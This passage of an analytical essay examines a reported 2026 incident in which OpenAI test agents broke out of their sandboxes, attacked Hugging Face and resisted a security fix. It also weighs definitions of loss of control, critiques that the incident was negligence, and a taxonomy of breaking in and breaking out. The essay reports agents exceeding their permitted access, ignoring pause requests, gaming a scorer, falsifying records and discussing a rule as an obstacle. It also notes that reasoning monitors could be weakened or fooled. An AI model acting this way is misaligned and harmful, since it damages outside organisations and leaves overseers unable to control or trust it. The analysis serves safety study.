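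The criticism is weakest on the agents' motive, because METR's account is less favourable to OpenAI than the company's own, and OpenAI's report confirms much of what METR says. The criticism is much stronger on what METR left out. Information about the events of 13 to 19 July, when agents gained the most power over their developer's systems, comes from OpenAI's account, which it prepared with help from the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers.

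### Which definitions the incident meets

OpenAI wanted its agents to hack only the software in the test. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks. Nobody has produced evidence that a person wanted Hugging Face attacked, so the incident was not misuse. It was an accident in the broad sense. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, it was misalignment rather than a mistake, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

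Control is harder to judge. For days the agents ignored the limits OpenAI had set, and the company couldn't direct activity it didn't know about. But the models were running on OpenAI's computers, and the activity stopped when staff moved to end the runs. For most of this time, OpenAI probably could have stopped the agents but didn't know what they were doing. Oversight failed first, and that caused much of the loss of control. In early July, for example, the security team repaired the service without understanding what the agents had been doing with it, and within days the agents were using it in the same way again.

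Because people regained control at a bearable cost, the incident falls outside the strictest official definitions. The broader ones cover it.

| Text | Does the incident meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone plan, Singapore Consensus, safety reports of 2025 and 2026 | No | OpenAI could and did stop the agents |
| EU code | On a broad reading | People couldn't reliably direct the agents, but could shut them down |
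| UN panel's brief | On a broad reading | People couldn't reliably direct or constrain the agents, but could stop them |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents broke their operators' rules and went beyond their intended scope |
| California's SB 53 | Not as a loss-of-control incident | It caused no known death or injury |

The EU and UN wording fits this incident better than it fit the coding agent that deleted a database. Somebody stopped that agent easily, but the first attempt to restore order at OpenAI failed, which makes it hard to argue that people could still "reliably" control the agents. California's separate rule on models that deceive their developers might also apply, because the agents falsified records during a test of hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show that the falsification materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

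The incident is most likely a deviation, the lowest degree on Stix and colleagues' loss-of-control scale. A bounded loss of control would have to cost at least $1.4 billion, and nothing suggests that this incident did. OpenAI reports significant expense and delays to its research, but much of this came from efforts to prevent a repeat rather than from the harm itself.

The label "deviation" fits badly in one respect, because a deviation is supposed to be easy to contain and this incident wasn't. The incident did little damage relative to its persistence, so it is the kind of case they wanted researchers to look for, in which the two axes of their chart lead to different classifications.

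The incident also fell far short of an uncontrolled AGI. The agents did not control electricity, water or any other service that people need to live, so Hugging Face could shut them out without cutting off anyone's supply.

### The incident as a warning

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with people's intentions. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Its main point is that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

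OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra wrote that it was far larger and more complex than any misalignment incident on record, and that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory". In *Going rogue*, Häggström considers it the clearest warning yet that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of ability.

The incident differs from the 44 in METR's earlier catalogue mainly because the agents cooperated. Some studied the scorer while others built tools or recruited volunteers, and the group kept its knowledge when individual runs ended. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what a thousand of them might do together. But the agents also duplicated work, ignored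 requests to pause and got in one another's way.

A sceptic can answer that the incident shows only what happens when a company leaves its safeguards off. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which was not running its monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In another test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it had the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

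These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, after it knew what to look for. METR noticed that the agents took a lot of trouble over the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which is what these monitors read. Agents that wanted to deceive people might be more careful. The incident is therefore good evidence that existing safeguards could have stopped these agents, but much weaker evidence that they would stop agents that tried to hide.

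### The incident as negligence

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel chose the wrong subject. They see the harmful shortcuts as the logical result of OpenAI's decisions, not a failure of the system, because the company gave agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They think that talk of misalignment shifts the blame from the company to its software and makes an ordinary failure of security and supervision look like a technical mystery. They also argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour would already justify action, without contested predictions of catastrophe.

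OpenAI's own chronology supports much of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Jackson and Ford add that another team found related activity on 27 June, after an automated alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the tests continued after the June alert, and that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

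OpenAI says in its defence that knowledge of these events didn't reach the right people. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI also says that it had tested the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. This argument has some force, since a careful company might also have missed those flaws. But the lack of internal communication is a poor excuse, because a company that runs such tests is responsible for making sure that its teams share what they discover.

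Nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on another company, but by the end of June some of its staff had good reason to expect that agents would get onto the internet again, and the tests continued. That looks more like negligence than bad luck, although a court would need to know who knew what, and when.

The incident can involve both negligence and loss of control, however, because negligence explains why the agents were able to do what they did, and loss of control describes the situation that resulted. A driver who ignores a warning light and whose brakes then fail has been careless and has also lost control of the car. Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel's language can draw attention away from the company, but their description of the cause is very close to the usual account of misalignment and to Wiener's 1960 warning.

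The harder disagreement is over remedies. The panel accepts that liability is an established way to make companies pay for unsafe activity, but it sees difficulties in proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for any one firm. Causation and reasonable care look manageable in this case because OpenAI has published a dated list of the signals it missed. The size of the losses isn't a problem when the damage is a few compromised servers, but it would be if agents shut down a country's electricity, because no company could pay for that.

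### Did the agents go "rogue"?

Other critics object mainly to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful comparison with human beings that produces good headlines and hides more important issues. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, thinks the word lets companies such as OpenAI escape responsibility, because it suggests that software has desires and can act independently.

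The technology law scholar Deven Desai makes this argument most specifically in *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). Desai says "rogue" suggests that the agents were beyond their makers' control and that the companies could have done little about it. The article compares the agents to the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which treats a real nuclear war as a game to be won. Desai argues that developers who don't specify what software may do shouldn't be surprised when it tries every available way to reach its goal.

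This is a fair criticism of much of the coverage, since OpenAI had effective safeguards that it wasn't using. But a lack of specified limits doesn't fully explain the incident, because the agents had instructions to use only the intended weakness and a warning that they would fail if they did anything else. They discussed this rule at length and treated it as an obstacle to a passing score. More rules may not help much if a system responds to each one by looking for a way to appear to have followed it.

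Tucker and colleagues also warn against inferring intentions from the agents' messages, because a model's written reasoning is only text that is plausible given its training and the situation. The panel uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour and says that these words don't imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel forgets this when it describes agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for the group.

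The warning is sensible, but the main findings don't depend on taking every message at face value. The agents already had a way to produce the right flag and attacked anyway, which counts against the answer-key explanation whatever their messages meant. Falsifying records is also an action, and can be judged without interpreting the messages. An engineer trying to prevent the next incident needs to know what a system tends to do under pressure, but doesn't need to settle whether it wants anything.

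"Rogue" fits these agents in the everyday sense of a system that does something nobody directed and its operators would forbid. The word misleads when readers take it to mean conscious, malicious or unstoppable. People can also drop it without dismissing the danger. The same Techdirt article reports, with some sympathy, that worried researchers want AI development to slow down.

### Breaking in, breaking out and the later cases

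Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, offers a more useful vocabulary by dividing such activity into four types:

- Breaking in, where an AI gains unauthorised access to somebody's systems.
- Breaking out, where it gets past the limits of the environment it is supposed to stay in.
- Full escape, where it gets away from its developer altogether.
- Insider infiltration, where it works against an organisation from within.

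Sourbut thinks the first two have happened and the others are still hypothetical, though perhaps close. The agents at OpenAI broke out of their sandboxes and then broke into Hugging Face. They didn't fully escape, because they still depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Their week inside OpenAI's network was closer to infiltration, but they don't seem to have built a lasting presence there, and an alert exposed them.

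The types need different remedies. Better isolation makes it harder for an agent to break out, but it doesn't stop an agent that is allowed to use the internet from breaking into a website. Observers don't always agree on which type an incident is. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* counted only the Hugging Face case as a breakout among the incidents known by early August, whereas Techdirt also treats the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute as an escape from a sandbox.

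Techdirt also describes an earlier case that came to light in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and from 26 May some of them edited it under a name that looked identical to an administrator's. OpenAI had apparently known about this for months. Desai mentions that Anthropic's Claude broke into the systems of four companies and that Google's Gemini broke into three during cybersecurity experiments. Desai also cites a news report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents.

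In late September Higgins described several newly disclosed cases in which OpenAI agents that couldn't complete their tasks had entered outside databases, including Australian and American government ones. Sourbut mentions Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, among the systems exposed to such break-ins. Breaking into a database connected with an essential service falls far short of running the service. Higgins doubts that OpenAI had forbidden the agents to enter outside servers. If Higgins is right, better sandboxes would not have prevented those breaches.

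Since the July attack, OpenAI has required monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This protection could fail if agents found a way to weaken the monitors, which is a concern because the agents in July gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network.

It isn't clear whether European law would require a company to report an incident like the one in July. The Next Web notes that the reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work. If they don't, they would miss some of the most capable models at the stage when developers run them with the fewest safeguards.
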